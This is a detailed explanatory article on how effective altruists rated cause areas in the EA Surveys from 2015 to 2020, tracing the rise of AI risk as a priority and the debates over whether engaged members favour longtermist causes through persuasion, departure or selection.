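# The 2020 EA Survey on cause priorities and the rise of AI risk

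## How the survey measures priorities, and what it found from 2015 to 2019

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources and to act on them. Many members give money to charities they judge unusually effective. Others choose a career for the good they expect to do in it, and the *EA Handbook* reports that hundreds of young people are doing so.

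Members of the movement disagree about which problem areas, or "causes", should receive money and careers. Global poverty is the traditional mainstay, and work on it often means paying for health programmes in poor countries. Respondents to the 2017 survey, for example, had given more to the Against Malaria Foundation than to any other organisation. Animal welfare is another long-standing cause. Several more concern disasters that could kill much or all of humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of control over advanced AI. Meta causes support the others, chiefly by researching priorities and building the movement.

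"AI risk" here means the survey's cause "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence". Members usually class it under longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or among the most, when deciding how to do good. They reason that powerful AI could end human history or permanently set its direction, affecting every later generation. A reader commenting on Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (2017) called AI a "powerful and tractable lever" on how the distant future turns out.

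The survey uses the label "longtermist" for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential), whatever a supporter's reasons. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade may work on it for the sake of people alive now. Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours said in a discussion of Todd (2020), *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, that a longtermist might want to work on economic empowerment, and a person with no special concern for the far future might want to work on AI. Todd's impression was that causes and worldviews still go together fairly well in practice.

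### Who answers

The EA Survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, which was called .impact until 2017. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now conducts it, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Effective Altruism Survey*. Anyone involved in the movement may take part, and *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited people "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely".

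The respondents are volunteers, and the demographics report in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* notes that no one can know how representative they are, because no one knows the true composition of the community. As a partial check, the .impact team released the 2015 survey first to the EA Facebook group alone, with instructions not to share it, so that they could compare one batch of known origin with the others. Todd estimated that about 40% of engaged members answered in 2019, basing this partly on a comparison between the number of respondents from particular organisations and the size of their staff. Nobody has a comparable estimate for less engaged people, who have less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about the movement.

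### The rating scale and its two summaries

Respondents have rated causes on a five-point scale since 2015. The year before, they had only two options for each cause, and there was no survey in 2016, according to the cause report in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which continued the series. The points of the scale are:

- 5: "This cause should be the top priority"
- 4: "This cause should be a near-top priority"
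- 3: "This cause deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities"
- 2: "I do not think this is a priority, but should receive some resources"
- 1: "I do not think any resources should be devoted to this cause"

People can also answer that they are not sure or have not considered a cause, and the analysts leave those answers out.

Two common summaries of the ratings are the top-priority share, which is the percentage of respondents who give a cause a 5, and the mean rating. They can rank causes differently. Suppose five out of ten people give cause A a 5 and the other five give it a 2, while all ten give cause B a 4. Cause A has the higher top-priority share (50% against zero), but cause B has the higher mean (4 against 3.5). A cause with devoted supporters and many sceptics can therefore have a higher top-priority share but a lower mean than a cause that nearly everyone rates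 fairly highly.

Both summaries have flaws. The mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, a convenient assumption that may not match respondents' opinions. The share is harder to interpret because respondents could pick several top priorities, although a prompt told them to pick one. About 16% picked more than one in 2018 and 2019. For 2019, the analysts reported each cause's percentage of all top-priority answers rather than of respondents.

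The results also depend on how the survey divides up the causes. In 2015 and 2017 it had one entry for AI and one for all other concerns about the far future. In 2018 the team replaced the far-future entry with three: biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Longtermist causes now had four entries, while global poverty still had one, which covered health, education and economic development. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* acknowledged that this amounts to "splitting the vote", because people who share a concern for humanity's survival divide their 5s among four causes, and each appears to have little support compared with poverty. Splitting distorts mean ratings much less, since a respondent who gives AI risk a 5 can still give biosecurity a 4.

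The obvious fix is to combine the four causes and count each respondent once, but it is unclear which causes belong in the group, as the 2018 report acknowledged. Some respondents presumably put climate change, better decision-making or animal welfare at the top because they care about the long-term future. One reader of the 2017 results raised a more basic objection: the list mixes ends, such as animal welfare, with means, such as politics and rationality, so respondents are not choosing among options of the same kind.

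### From 2015 to 2018

.impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covered 2,352 people who considered themselves effective altruists, and 37% of them made poverty the top priority. Cause prioritisation, meaning research into which causes deserve support, came second with 9.4%, so AI had less than 9.4%.

Two years later poverty was still far ahead, but AI had become one of the main alternatives. *EA Survey 2017 Series: Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reported that 601 people, nearly 41%, called poverty the top priority, against about 19% for cause prioritisation and 16% for AI. The share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI had also fallen, from about 16% in the earlier surveys to about 6% in 2017. A cause's mean rating can rise a good deal when fewer people oppose it, even before many more people put it first.

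Vote splitting caused an argument over the 2017 figures almost immediately. The team had published the wrong chart, and a reader calculated from it that about 800 people had put AI or another far-future cause first, against 600 for poverty. On those numbers, the headline should have been that most effective altruists favoured the long-run future. The corrected counts were 237 for AI and 150 for the other far-future causes. Even if nobody chose both, that makes 387, well below the 601 for poverty, so poverty still led when the far-future causes were combined.

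AI also had more support in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 62.7% of respondents rated it a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. Bay Area respondents made up 3.7% of the sample but 9.6% of those who put AI first, so a survey that reached more Bay Area residents would have found more support for AI.

Tracking individuals across the same two surveys gives better evidence than comparing totals. Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who had answered both, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous, and counted how many had moved a cause into or out of the top two ratings. For AI, 19.6% moved it in and 3.8% moved it out, a net gain of 29 people. Other far-future causes had a net gain of 14, while poverty had a net loss of 8 and politics a net loss of 13. Poverty lost more support at the very top of the scale, where 19% of the group demoted it from first place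 and only 6% promoted it.

These people were moving away from poverty as a first choice, while the share choosing it in the whole sample did not fall (37% in 2015 and 41% in 2017). The most likely explanation is recruitment. In the 2017 sample, people who had learned of EA in 2014 or later were much more likely to favour poverty than those who had learned of it earlier, and a steady supply of such newcomers could hide a shift away from poverty among older members. Hurford and Barnett were cautious about this explanation because in 2015 newcomers had favoured poverty less than veterans did. Some of the gap in 2017 may reflect differences in what each year's recruits believed when they joined. The 184 people who answered twice are also a small and probably unusual group.

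The 2018 survey drew 2,601 self-identified effective altruists, of whom 2,455 rated at least one cause. Poverty led again, with 65% rating it a top or near-top priority. The same figure was between 31% and 48% for most other causes, and 22% each for nuclear security and mental health. The median rating was 4 for poverty and 3 for everything else. AI risk had the second-most top-priority ratings and climate change the third-most. Combining the four longtermist causes narrowed poverty's lead considerably but did not remove it.

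Priorities that year varied considerably between groups of respondents. Members of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made up about a fifth of the sample. They put AI risk, cause prioritisation and meta charities first much more often than other respondents did, and poverty much less often. Climate change ranked third in the whole sample but was among their least common choices. These differences were even larger for members who also belonged to LessWrong, a discussion site with a long history of concern about AI. Men were more likely than women to make AI risk a top priority (22.6% against 9.3%) and less likely to make climate change one (7.9% against 15.7%).

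Statistical models that combined group membership, diet, demographics and how people had come to EA accounted for at most 17% of the variation in cause preferences. Two people with the same profile could still disagree widely, and the analysts asked readers to treat any interpretation as highly tentative. When a reader of the *EA Survey 2018 Series* asked for yearly percentage changes, they were wary of calculating them because both the sample and the list of causes kept changing.

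### 2019: climate change, a forced choice and the people who switched

The 2019 survey broke the pattern of steady gains for AI risk, at least on one measure. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reported that poverty again received the most top-priority answers, but climate change had overtaken AI risk for second place. By mean rating, the order was poverty, cause prioritisation, AI risk, climate change and biosecurity. AI risk had fewer 5s than climate change but a higher average, so it must have had more 4s or fewer low ratings. The authors thought the gap in top-priority answers was not very substantial, and could not tell whether it came from a different sample, members changing their minds or new recruits who cared about the climate.

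That year the team also began to ask people how involved they were. Each respondent chose one of five levels, here in shortened form:

| Level | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No engagement | Has heard of EA but does not follow its ideas or content |
| 2 | Mild | A few articles, podcasts or events, or about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website |
| 3 | Moderate | Regular contact, such as a podcast subscription or local meetings; sometimes weighs EA principles in decisions on careers or donations |
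| 4 | Considerable | Extensive contact, such as attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup; often weighs the principles |
| 5 | High | Heavy involvement, perhaps leading a group or working at an EA organisation; relies heavily on the principles |

Highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes higher mean ratings than less engaged ones did, and people later disputed why. The new question also helps show who supported climate change. Todd found that poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%) were the most popular top causes among people at level 3.

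A second new question addressed vote splitting by requiring respondents to pick exactly one of five broad areas: global poverty, animal welfare, meta, "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", or other. The long-term future was the most popular, with 40.8% of 2,024 answers, even though global poverty was the most popular single cause in the same survey.

Vote splitting accounts for only part of the reversal. Even added together, the four longtermist causes came second to poverty in top-priority answers, so the long-term future must have gained support from elsewhere in the forced choice. Some came from people who had put other causes first: 46% of those who gave climate change a 5 picked the long-term future, as did 35% of those who favoured cause prioritisation. By comparison, 85% of those who gave AI risk a 5 picked it, and 87% of poverty's supporters stayed with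 poverty. The forced choice also included at least 337 people who hadn't given any listed cause a 5, since only 1,687 had used that rating. The wording probably helped too, because a person worried about climate disaster in this century could reasonably choose an option marked "catastrophic risk". The 40.8% is a fair measure of how many people lean toward that broad area when pressed, but it is far too high as a measure of support for AI risk.

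The team also asked whether people had prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% had. Among the switchers who named their old cause, 57% had left global poverty and 11% had left climate change. The team didn't ask what people had switched to, but inferred from their forced-choice answers that about 54% of switchers had moved to the long-term future.

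Movement between causes was more scattered in a stricter comparison, limited to the 572 switchers who had named an old cause and given exactly one current cause a 5. Those who had started with poverty had spread out over many causes. People who had prioritized poverty or animal welfare most often moved to AI risk, though well under half did. Of the people who chose poverty in the forced choice, 84% had never changed cause, whereas 55% of those who chose the long-term future had switched.

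These answers come from people who were still involved enough in 2019 to fill in the survey, and who were recalling their earlier views. Someone who joined to fight poverty, was put off by the movement's interest in AI and left in 2017 would be missing from the 42% who had switched, the 58% who had not, and all of the 2019 ratings.

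## The 2020 results

Rethink Priorities published David Moss and Jacob Schmiess's report on cause priorities in the 2020 survey on 29 July 2021. The survey had drawn 2,166 valid responses, about 14% fewer than the year before. One commenter blamed the fall on general fatigue in a pandemic year and pointed out that local groups and donor numbers were growing. Another thought it was one of several signs that the movement had stagnated.

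Of the respondents, 71% were men and 76% described themselves only as white. The median age was 27, and about four in five were under 35, though more than two thirds were no longer students. These figures were close to those of 2019, so changes in age or gender are unlikely to explain much of any difference between the two years' results.

The team cut its questions on religion, politics and diet from the 2020 survey to make room for others, so it could not repeat its 2018 check of whether diet was associated with particular cause preferences. Rethink Priorities also decided not to release an anonymised data set, according to *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis or group the causes differently.

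### The ranking

Respondents rated twelve causes on the same five-point scale as before. By mean rating, the causes fell into rough bands:

| Band | Causes |
|---|---|
| Highest | Global poverty |
| Second | Cause prioritisation; AI risk |
| Third | Biosecurity; climate change; EA movement building; other existential risks |
| Fourth | Animal welfare; broad longtermism |
| Lowest | Nuclear security; meta work other than movement building; mental health |

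Poverty's lead over every other cause was statistically significant, meaning that chance variation in who answered would rarely produce a gap that large. AI risk and cause prioritisation had almost the same mean. These three causes had also led in 2019.

Ratings of the longtermist causes varied widely. AI risk was in the second band and nuclear security in the lowest, although AI and nuclear war could both kill a large part of humanity. A general concern for humanity's survival therefore can't fully explain the high rating of AI risk. Respondents must also have believed something about AI in particular, perhaps that the danger was greater or that extra money and work would achieve more.

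Moss and Schmiess compared the means using a linear mixed model because each respondent could give up to twelve ratings, and ratings from the same person are related. Some people give high marks to nearly everything, while others are strict. Suppose one respondent gives poverty a 5 and AI risk a 4, and a stricter one gives them a 3 and a 2. Both put poverty one point ahead, but a simple test that treated the answers as coming from four unrelated people would not account for that agreement.

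The mixed model handles this by treating each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = average level for the cause + the respondent's general leniency or strictness + whatever is left over

The model estimates each person's leniency from all of their answers. Statisticians call this a "random" factor because they treat the respondents as a sample from a larger population. Accounting for leniency lets the model compare causes largely on how the same people rated them. It also helps with missing answers. If only lenient people rated nuclear security, for example, its raw average would be too high, and the model would partly correct for this.

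The method still assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, and it can't correct for people who never took the survey. A significant difference can also be small. Moss and Schmiess described the third band as having similar ratings, yet biosecurity and other existential risks differed significantly from each other, with an adjusted p-value of 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to guard against false positives. Without it, about three of the 66 possible pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all twelve causes had equal support.

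Moss and Schmiess also reported the percentage of respondents who rated each cause the top priority, but advised readers not to rely on these figures. They wrote that the percentages make for simple headlines but use only one level of the scale, and that the full range of responses is probably more informative. They singled out only the percentage for biosecurity (labelled "Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness" in the survey), which rose from 4% in 2018 and 2019 to 6% in 2020.

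That is 50% more supporters, but from a very small base and in the middle of a pandemic. Many members had presumably thought about pandemics before Covid-19 and already decided how they compared with other problems. A respondent who raised biosecurity from a 3 to a 4 because of Covid-19 would also not change the top-priority share.

### Changes since 2015

The clearest changes in mean ratings since 2015 were a steady fall for global poverty and rises for AI risk and animal welfare. Ratings for cause prioritisation, meta and the remaining neartermist causes stayed roughly level. Ratings for the other existential risks had risen slightly since 2018.

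Respondents could give both poverty and AI risk a 5, so AI risk's rating could rise without poverty's falling. The drop in poverty's mean rating therefore shows that respondents in later years did rate it lower than those in earlier years. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since, according to the survey report, neartermists might have dropped out while longtermists joined. After five years of decline, poverty was still rated significantly higher than every other cause.

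Poverty's mean rating and the share of respondents who put it first did not move together between 2015 and 2017. The share did not fall, so any fall in the mean must have come from more people giving poverty middling or low ratings.

Changes to the list of causes make some of the trends much firmer than others:

| Cause | When the survey included it |
|---|---|
| AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare, cause prioritisation | Every survey since 2015 |
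| Climate change | Every survey since 2015, but as "environmentalism" until 2017 |
| Meta | Every survey since 2015, in two parts in 2020 |
| Politics; far-future causes other than AI | 2015 and 2017 |
| Biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks | Since 2018 |
| Rationality and decision-making | Until 2019 |
| Broad longtermism | New in 2020 |

The trends for AI risk and poverty are among the most reliable because both causes were on the list throughout. Climate change is harder to track, since someone who cares about global warming may not care about much else that counts as environmentalism. Broad longtermism, which the survey defined as longtermist work "other than existential risks", had no trend data, so its place in the fourth band in 2020 doesn't show whether support for it was growing or shrinking.

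The 2020 survey replaced the earlier "Meta" entry with two, one for movement building and one for all other meta work, because an organisation had asked the team to list movement building separately. When readers asked what the difference was, Moss replied that there was no particular theory behind the split. About 44% of respondents rated movement building higher, 43% rated the two the same and about 12% preferred the other meta work. Movement building also had about as much support as "Meta" had in earlier years. Moss concluded that most people had probably understood the old entry to mean movement building. Comparing the old entry with the average of the two new ones would therefore show a decline that came mainly from the new wording.

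The team dropped rationality and decision-making from the list in 2020, but also asked people to name any other causes that should be priorities. Better decision-making and institutional reform were among the most common of the 442 answers the team could classify, along with protecting democracy from authoritarianism. Some support for the dropped entry evidently remained, but the ratings no longer measured it.

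A few people also wrote in "s-risk", the risk of suffering on an enormous scale in the future. Moss said that almost all of them were highly engaged, as one might expect, since people seldom come across the idea until they know the movement well. He thought the numbers were too small, and the way answers were sorted too subjective, to track such causes from year to year.

### Three groups of causes

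The labels "longtermist", "meta" and "neartermist" in the 2020 report come partly from exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden attitudes that could explain why people's answers to different questions are correlated.

The analyst starts with the correlation between the ratings of each pair of causes, which measures whether people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. The analyst then looks for a small number of underlying variables, or factors, that could produce these correlations. For instance, if the same people tend to favour AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, a single attitude might explain all three ratings.

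Next, the procedure gives each cause a "loading" on each factor. A high loading means ratings of the cause follow the factor closely, and a low one means they mostly depend on something else. Analysts usually group causes by their highest loadings. The analysis is "exploratory" because analysts don't specify beforehand which causes belong together. They name the factors afterwards, based on what the causes in each group seem to have in common.

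Moss and Schmiess found the same three factors, with the same causes in each, across a series of models. A companion Rethink Priorities report on respondents' experience of the community lists two of these groups of causes in full. The longtermist group contained AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks and broad longtermism. The meta group contained cause prioritisation, movement building and other meta work. That leaves global poverty, climate change, mental health and animal welfare for the neartermist group.

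Broad longtermism and animal welfare loaded only very weakly on their factors, so someone's ratings of the other causes in each group did little to predict how they would rate these two. The companion report treated animal welfare as its own category. In a later discussion, a member of the survey team said that animal welfare did not fit clearly among the neartermist causes, since it was about as closely associated with biosecurity as with global poverty. Its rise therefore can't simply be counted as a gain for the neartermist side.

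The poor fit of broad longtermism is more surprising. If the longtermist factor measured belief in longtermism, broad longtermism should have been one of its best indicators. The factor may mainly reflect concern about catastrophes, which broad longtermism explicitly excluded. Or many respondents may have had no clear idea what the entry covered and answered more or less haphazardly. The survey report describes the interpretation of the factors as open to debate, and says that one of them may reflect support for reducing existential risk.

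The survey team has also suggested that people might divide over which evidence they trust rather than how much they care about the future. Someone who trusts trials of health programmes but distrusts arguments about events that have never happened would rate poverty high and AI risk low, even if they cared a lot about future generations. Factor analysis can't tell these explanations apart because it shows only which ratings go together, so the reasons have to come from other questions.

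### Engagement and gender

Moss and Schmiess averaged each respondent's ratings within each of the three groups of causes. For example, a respondent who rated the five longtermist causes 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4 would have a longtermist score of 4. Moss and Schmiess then used another mixed model to compare these scores by engagement and gender.

Average support for longtermist and meta causes rose with engagement, while support for neartermist causes fell. AI risk is only one of five causes in the longtermist average, so if its rating rose by one point and the other four stayed the same, the average would rise by just 0.2. A similar rise could come from higher ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security, with no change in AI risk. The group result is therefore consistent with engaged members being especially keen on AI risk, but doesn't establish it.

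The model included only engagement and gender, to keep it simple, so it did not account for other characteristics such as age. The least engaged respondents were considerably older on average than the rest. If older people favour neartermist causes for reasons unrelated to engagement, some of the apparent effect of engagement would be an effect of age. Rethink Priorities had cautioned in its report on the 2019 survey against inferring too strong a link between involvement and priorities, because its measures of priorities were imperfect and the survey might miss some of the influences on them.

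More engaged respondents leaned further toward longtermist and meta causes, both among men and among everyone else, whom the report grouped as "non-male". The relationship between engagement and ratings differed somewhat between the two groups, and the difference was statistically significant. Non-male respondents rated neartermist causes higher than men did at every level of engagement, but among the more engaged, both groups rated longtermist causes about equally highly.

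Highly engaged women and other non-male members thus rated longtermist causes at least as highly as highly engaged men did, and they rated neartermist causes higher. In the 2018 survey, men were more than twice as likely as women to make AI risk a top priority, but that figure isn't directly comparable. It covered people at all levels of engagement, concerned AI risk alone and counted only ratings of 5, so it excluded anyone who gave AI risk a 4.

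The link with engagement also affects how to read the rest of the results, since engaged people are more likely to take the survey. When a reader asked how many members were longtermists, Moss said that 68.5% of respondents in 2020 had agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism and 17.7% had disagreed. The remaining 14% or so did neither. Because agreement varied with engagement, he expected the share of people who don't agree to be higher in the wider community.

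The 68.5% is far above the 40.8% who chose the long-term future in the 2019 forced choice. Moss did not think the forced choice clearly separated longtermists from neartermists. Support for meta causes was strongly associated with support for longtermist ones, so some people who picked meta were surely longtermists. Respondents could also agree with the 2020 statement without giving up any other area, whereas the forced choice allowed only one. Many of those who agreed presumably also rated global poverty highly, since it came first in a sample where more than two thirds endorsed longtermism.

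Moss's caution about the sample also applies to the ranking of causes. If less engaged people had answered at the same rate as the most engaged, poverty would probably have had a larger lead and the longtermist causes lower average ratings. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of respondents at level 3 of the engagement scale fell slightly and the share at level 4 rose slightly. That shift would tend to raise the longtermist average a little even if nobody had changed their opinion.

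## Why engaged members favoured AI risk: persuasion, departure or selection

Members had been arguing about the link between engagement and longtermism for more than a year before the 2020 results came out. The argument grew out of complaints about the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting where the organisers asked experienced staff of EA organisations how the movement should divide its resources. Critics said the answers did not reflect the views of ordinary members, and often cited the EA Survey as evidence. In May 2020 Todd argued in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* that the leaders' priorities were close to those of the most engaged members, and that the gap was instead between these members and people who were newer or only moderately involved.

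Leaders at the 2019 forum wanted to give 54% of resources to longtermist causes, 20% to meta and 24% to near-term causes. Among survey respondents at level 5 of the engagement scale, 48% chose a longtermist cause as their top cause, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one. Only 33 people answered the leaders' questionnaire, while about 450 survey respondents put themselves at level 5. Todd estimated that the whole community had around 1,000 people at that level. Including respondents at level 4 lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%, which he still considered fairly close to the leaders' figures. At level 3, global poverty and climate change were the most common top causes.

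The leaders described an ideal portfolio, while the survey respondents chose a top cause. Suppose everyone in both groups thinks AI risk is the best cause but would give it only half the money. The leaders' figure for AI would be 50% and the respondents' figure 100%, although the two groups agree completely. The groups could also disagree and still produce similar percentages. Todd himself pointed out that the questions differed, and added that some leaders might have proposed a portfolio to represent the community rather than their own views.

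The leaders were also an unusual group. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, the organisers acknowledged that the event "did skew longtermist". They listed employers including Open Philanthropy (the movement's largest funder), several institutes that study existential risk and two animal organisations, but no global health charity.

Todd conceded that his comparison might be circular, because the description of level 5 mentions working at an EA organisation, and people who aren't already longtermists may find it hard to get such a job. He therefore repeated the comparison with EA Forum members, whom a critic of the leaders had suggested as a fairer sample, and got a similar result.

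### Three explanations

There are at least three ways in which the most engaged members could have come to favour longtermist causes:

- **Persuasion:** people learn more about the arguments as they get involved, and change their minds.
- **Departure:** people who disagree with the emphasis on longtermism leave, or stay in touch but do less.
- **Selection:** longtermists find it easier to get the jobs and conference places that count as high engagement, so they are overrepresented at the top of the scale from the start.

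Persuasion, departure and selection could all produce the same survey result. For example, half of a group of 120 new members might favour poverty and half the long-term future. If they all become highly engaged and 30 of the poverty supporters change their minds, 90 of the 120 (75%) will favour the long-term future. If nobody changes their mind but 40 poverty supporters leave, 60 of the remaining 80 will favour it, which is also 75%. If nobody leaves or changes their mind, but all 60 longtermists and only 20 of the poverty supporters find jobs at EA organisations, 75% of the people at level 5 will again be longtermists.

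The explanations imply different patterns over time. If persuasion is the main cause, the same people's ratings would move toward longtermist causes over several years. If departure is the main cause, the ratings of those who stay would change little, but people who prioritise global poverty would drop out of later surveys faster than longtermists. If selection is the main cause, the gap between more and less engaged members would appear early, and would be smaller when researchers measure engagement in ways that don't depend on jobs or conferences.

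Denise Melchin suggested in the first comment on Todd's post that, because longtermism had become a dominant outlook in the community, people who didn't share it might now call themselves less engaged, or stop identifying with EA, without changing their donations or career plans. The same process could distort comparisons by length of involvement, since the long-time members who take the survey are the ones who stayed. Todd agreed that this might be a factor, along with people changing their minds. He thought it supported his main point, because the problem would then be that people were leaving over the core's unusual priorities, rather than that the leaders failed to represent the core.

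Michael Plant shared Melchin's worry and thought Todd was too relaxed about how the agreement had come about. Plant argued that if the leaders and the most engaged members agreed because everyone else had left, that was hardly a good result for anyone who valued representativeness. From what he had seen, more people had left than had been won over, though he said he'd be happy to be proved wrong. He suggested that the organisers could invite a more representative group to the forum. Todd replied that he wasn't taking a position on how much representativeness mattered. He wanted people to think about how to run a community whose newcomers had mainstream priorities and whose core had some unusual ones.

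Todd's figures may show that leaders and engaged members agreed in 2019, but Plant seems right that they can't show the movement reached this agreement in a healthy way. This matters because Todd went on to suggest designing events such as EA Global around the core's priorities, which would be harder to defend if earlier events had driven the dissenters away.

Jonas Vollmer had the opposite impression from Plant, as he knew many more people who had moved to longtermism than people who had left because of it. Melchin wondered how many of those who had moved would call themselves converts. Melchin might have looked like one, but felt fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of personal ones. Others might have felt that they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Michelle Hutchinson reported having cared about the long-run future since about 2009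 but not knowing how to act on it until much later. Neither had really been persuaded in the way one might infer from a simple count of people who changed causes.

### The evidence

The best evidence for persuasion is that 42% of respondents in 2019 said they had changed cause, often to the long-term future. That is too many people to dismiss, even allowing for cases like Melchin's, but the figure does not measure how many had left.

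In response to Melchin, Moss looked at EA Forum members, who are highly engaged as a group. Between 2017 and 2019 they moved only slightly toward longtermist causes, and their views were more stable than those of the full sample. If many non-longtermists had left the Forum in those years without similar people replacing them, the shift should have been larger. The stability is also evidence against a wave of conversions among people already that involved. Moss noted that non-longtermists might have been leaving before 2017, when the cause question had a different format, which made comparisons difficult.

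He also thought Forum membership was a better measure than the engagement scale for this purpose. Heavily longtermist discussion might put some people off the Forum, but the Forum still covered a range of causes, whereas jobs at EA organisations and attendance at EA Global selected more directly for longtermism.

Some people lost interest because of disagreements about causes. In the 2019 survey, 18% of those who answered said their interest in EA had fallen over the past year, while 43% said it had risen. Among those who explained a fall, the most common reason was being too busy (18%), followed by a mismatch over causes (12%). Some were frustrated that a single cause dominated the movement. At most about 40 people, out of more than 1,900, cited a mismatch over causes. The survey team found no cause whose supporters were especially likely to have lost interest.

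To learn about people who had left, the team asked respondents whether they knew anyone who had once been engaged and no longer was. Only 27% did, but among those who knew more than ten members well enough to ask a favour, 72% did. Respondents chose from a list of reasons for these people's disengagement, and the most common choices were a lack of motivation or interest in EA's ideas (31%) and bad experiences with other members (30%). Departures were apparently common, but many had causes other than longtermism.

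Other people drift away before they are involved enough to count as having left. The commenter Khorton reported that women in London were as likely as men to attend a first EA event, but less and less likely to attend further ones. Some of them hadn't seen how the events would help them do good. Since women in the surveys rated neartermist causes higher than men did, these early exits would make the engaged group more longtermist without anyone changing their mind.

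Rethink Priorities found that respondents to the 2020 survey who rated longtermist causes highly were more satisfied with the EA community. It measured satisfaction by averaging two answers, one on how satisfied respondents were with the community and one on how it compared to their ideal. Respondents who rated neartermist causes above their own average for all causes were slightly less satisfied, while those who did the same for animal welfare or meta causes were more satisfied. When asked what they disliked about EA, people most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity, or having little interest in the causes the movement prioritised most.

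This makes departure more plausible, since dissatisfied people are presumably more likely to leave. The true link may also be stronger than it appears in the survey, because the unhappiest supporters of global poverty work could have left already. But respondents who had been involved for longer were less satisfied, the opposite of what one would expect if unhappy members had been steadily leaving. This could be because satisfaction declines over the years among those who stay. The analysts were reluctant to draw causal conclusions from any of these results.

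A reader of the 2020 cause report asked whether engagement made people longtermist or whether sceptics lost interest. Moss replied that departures probably explained part of the pattern. He added that more engaged respondents were more longtermist even among people who had joined in the same year, and that priorities were more clearly associated with engagement than with time in the movement.

Comparing people who joined in the same year rules out the explanation that long-standing members are both more engaged and more longtermist because the movement was different when they joined. It also counts against the idea that people gradually become longtermist just by being around for a long time. But persuasion, departure and selection all remain possible. Of two people who joined in 2018, the more engaged one may have read more and been convinced, the less engaged one may have disliked the focus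 on AI and cut back, or the more engaged one may have been a longtermist all along and found a job more easily.

Among the most engaged people who had joined since 2016, Moss found that those involved for longer were visibly less neartermist. He said he would expect roughly this pattern if neartermists were dropping out, though it would be odd for that to happen only among the most engaged.

A single survey cannot show which explanation is right because it records people's engagement and priorities at the same moment, not which came first. Moss suggested estimating how many neartermists normally switch and comparing that with how the priorities of each year's recruits changed across several surveys. For example, suppose 60 out of every 100 people who joined in 2016 favoured neartermist causes at first, and a tenth of neartermists switch each year. A year later, about 54 out of 100 should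 still favour those causes. If the survey found only 45, departures would be a natural explanation for the shortfall. The weak point is the switching rate, which has to be estimated from people who stayed. In 2021 the team also had only two years of data on engagement.

### Do donors count as engaged?

The engagement scale may also understate the commitment of people who donate rather than work directly on EA causes. Someone who works at an ordinary company and gives away a large part of their salary could reasonably choose level 3, while a junior employee of an EA organisation chooses level 5. Grayden, a commenter on Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024), the report on the 2022 survey, argued that the scale was mainly about direct work, so people interested in global health would appear less engaged even if they were just as committed. Grayden thought the Leaders Forum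 had a similar problem because its organisers had historically not invited people who promoted global health.

Moss strongly agreed that engagement was not the same as commitment or impact. But he said other measures also showed the link with longtermism, including whether people had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a share of their income. In the sample, pledgers favoured longtermist over neartermist causes significantly more than others did. People can take the pledge without working at an EA organisation, so the wording of the engagement scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who gives to malaria charities every year but takes no interest in the movement may never see the survey.

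### Money and influence

The priorities of engaged members were very different from where the movement's money went. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd estimated how the movement had divided its funding and labour in 2019:

| Area | Share of funding | Share of work by people at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health or poverty | 44% | 6% |
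| AI | 10% | 18% |
| Farm animal welfare (all animal welfare for work) | 13% | 10% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% |

The funding figures come mostly from Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over three years, and from donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. The total was about $416 million. The labour figures come from the 2019 survey, where people could name several causes they were working on. Todd described the estimates as extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved. He still thought it was unfair to say that AI dominated the movement when it received 10% of the funding.

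That conclusion depends on whether one counts money or people. The funding figures probably reflect a commitment to global health, but 80,000 Hours noted that GiveWell attracted many donors who would not fund other causes. The labour figures have the opposite bias. As one reader pointed out, global health already had a huge workforce outside the movement, so a grant for malaria nets could pay many people who would not have taken the EA Survey. Work on AI risk relied much more on people in the movement.

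Todd then compared the actual split with what leaders wanted. At a similar meeting in 2020, with a higher share of staff from longtermist organisations, leaders wanted about 28% of resources to go to AI and 9% to global poverty. Todd estimated that AI received 13% of money and labour combined and global poverty 30%, though he warned that the value he had put on a year's work could be wrong by a factor of ten. He concluded that global health had more than its ideal share. He hoped other areas would grow rather than global health shrink, but advised people who were unsure which area to work on to lean away from global health.

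Critics have argued that the original cause may be funding. In another comment on Elsey and Moss's report, Devon Fritz cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the funding for meta work, and said that most of this funding went to longtermism. Fritz argued that when funders pay mainly for one area to recruit and organise, it is unsurprising that the area gains supporters. He thought this disadvantage made global health's continued popularity more impressive.

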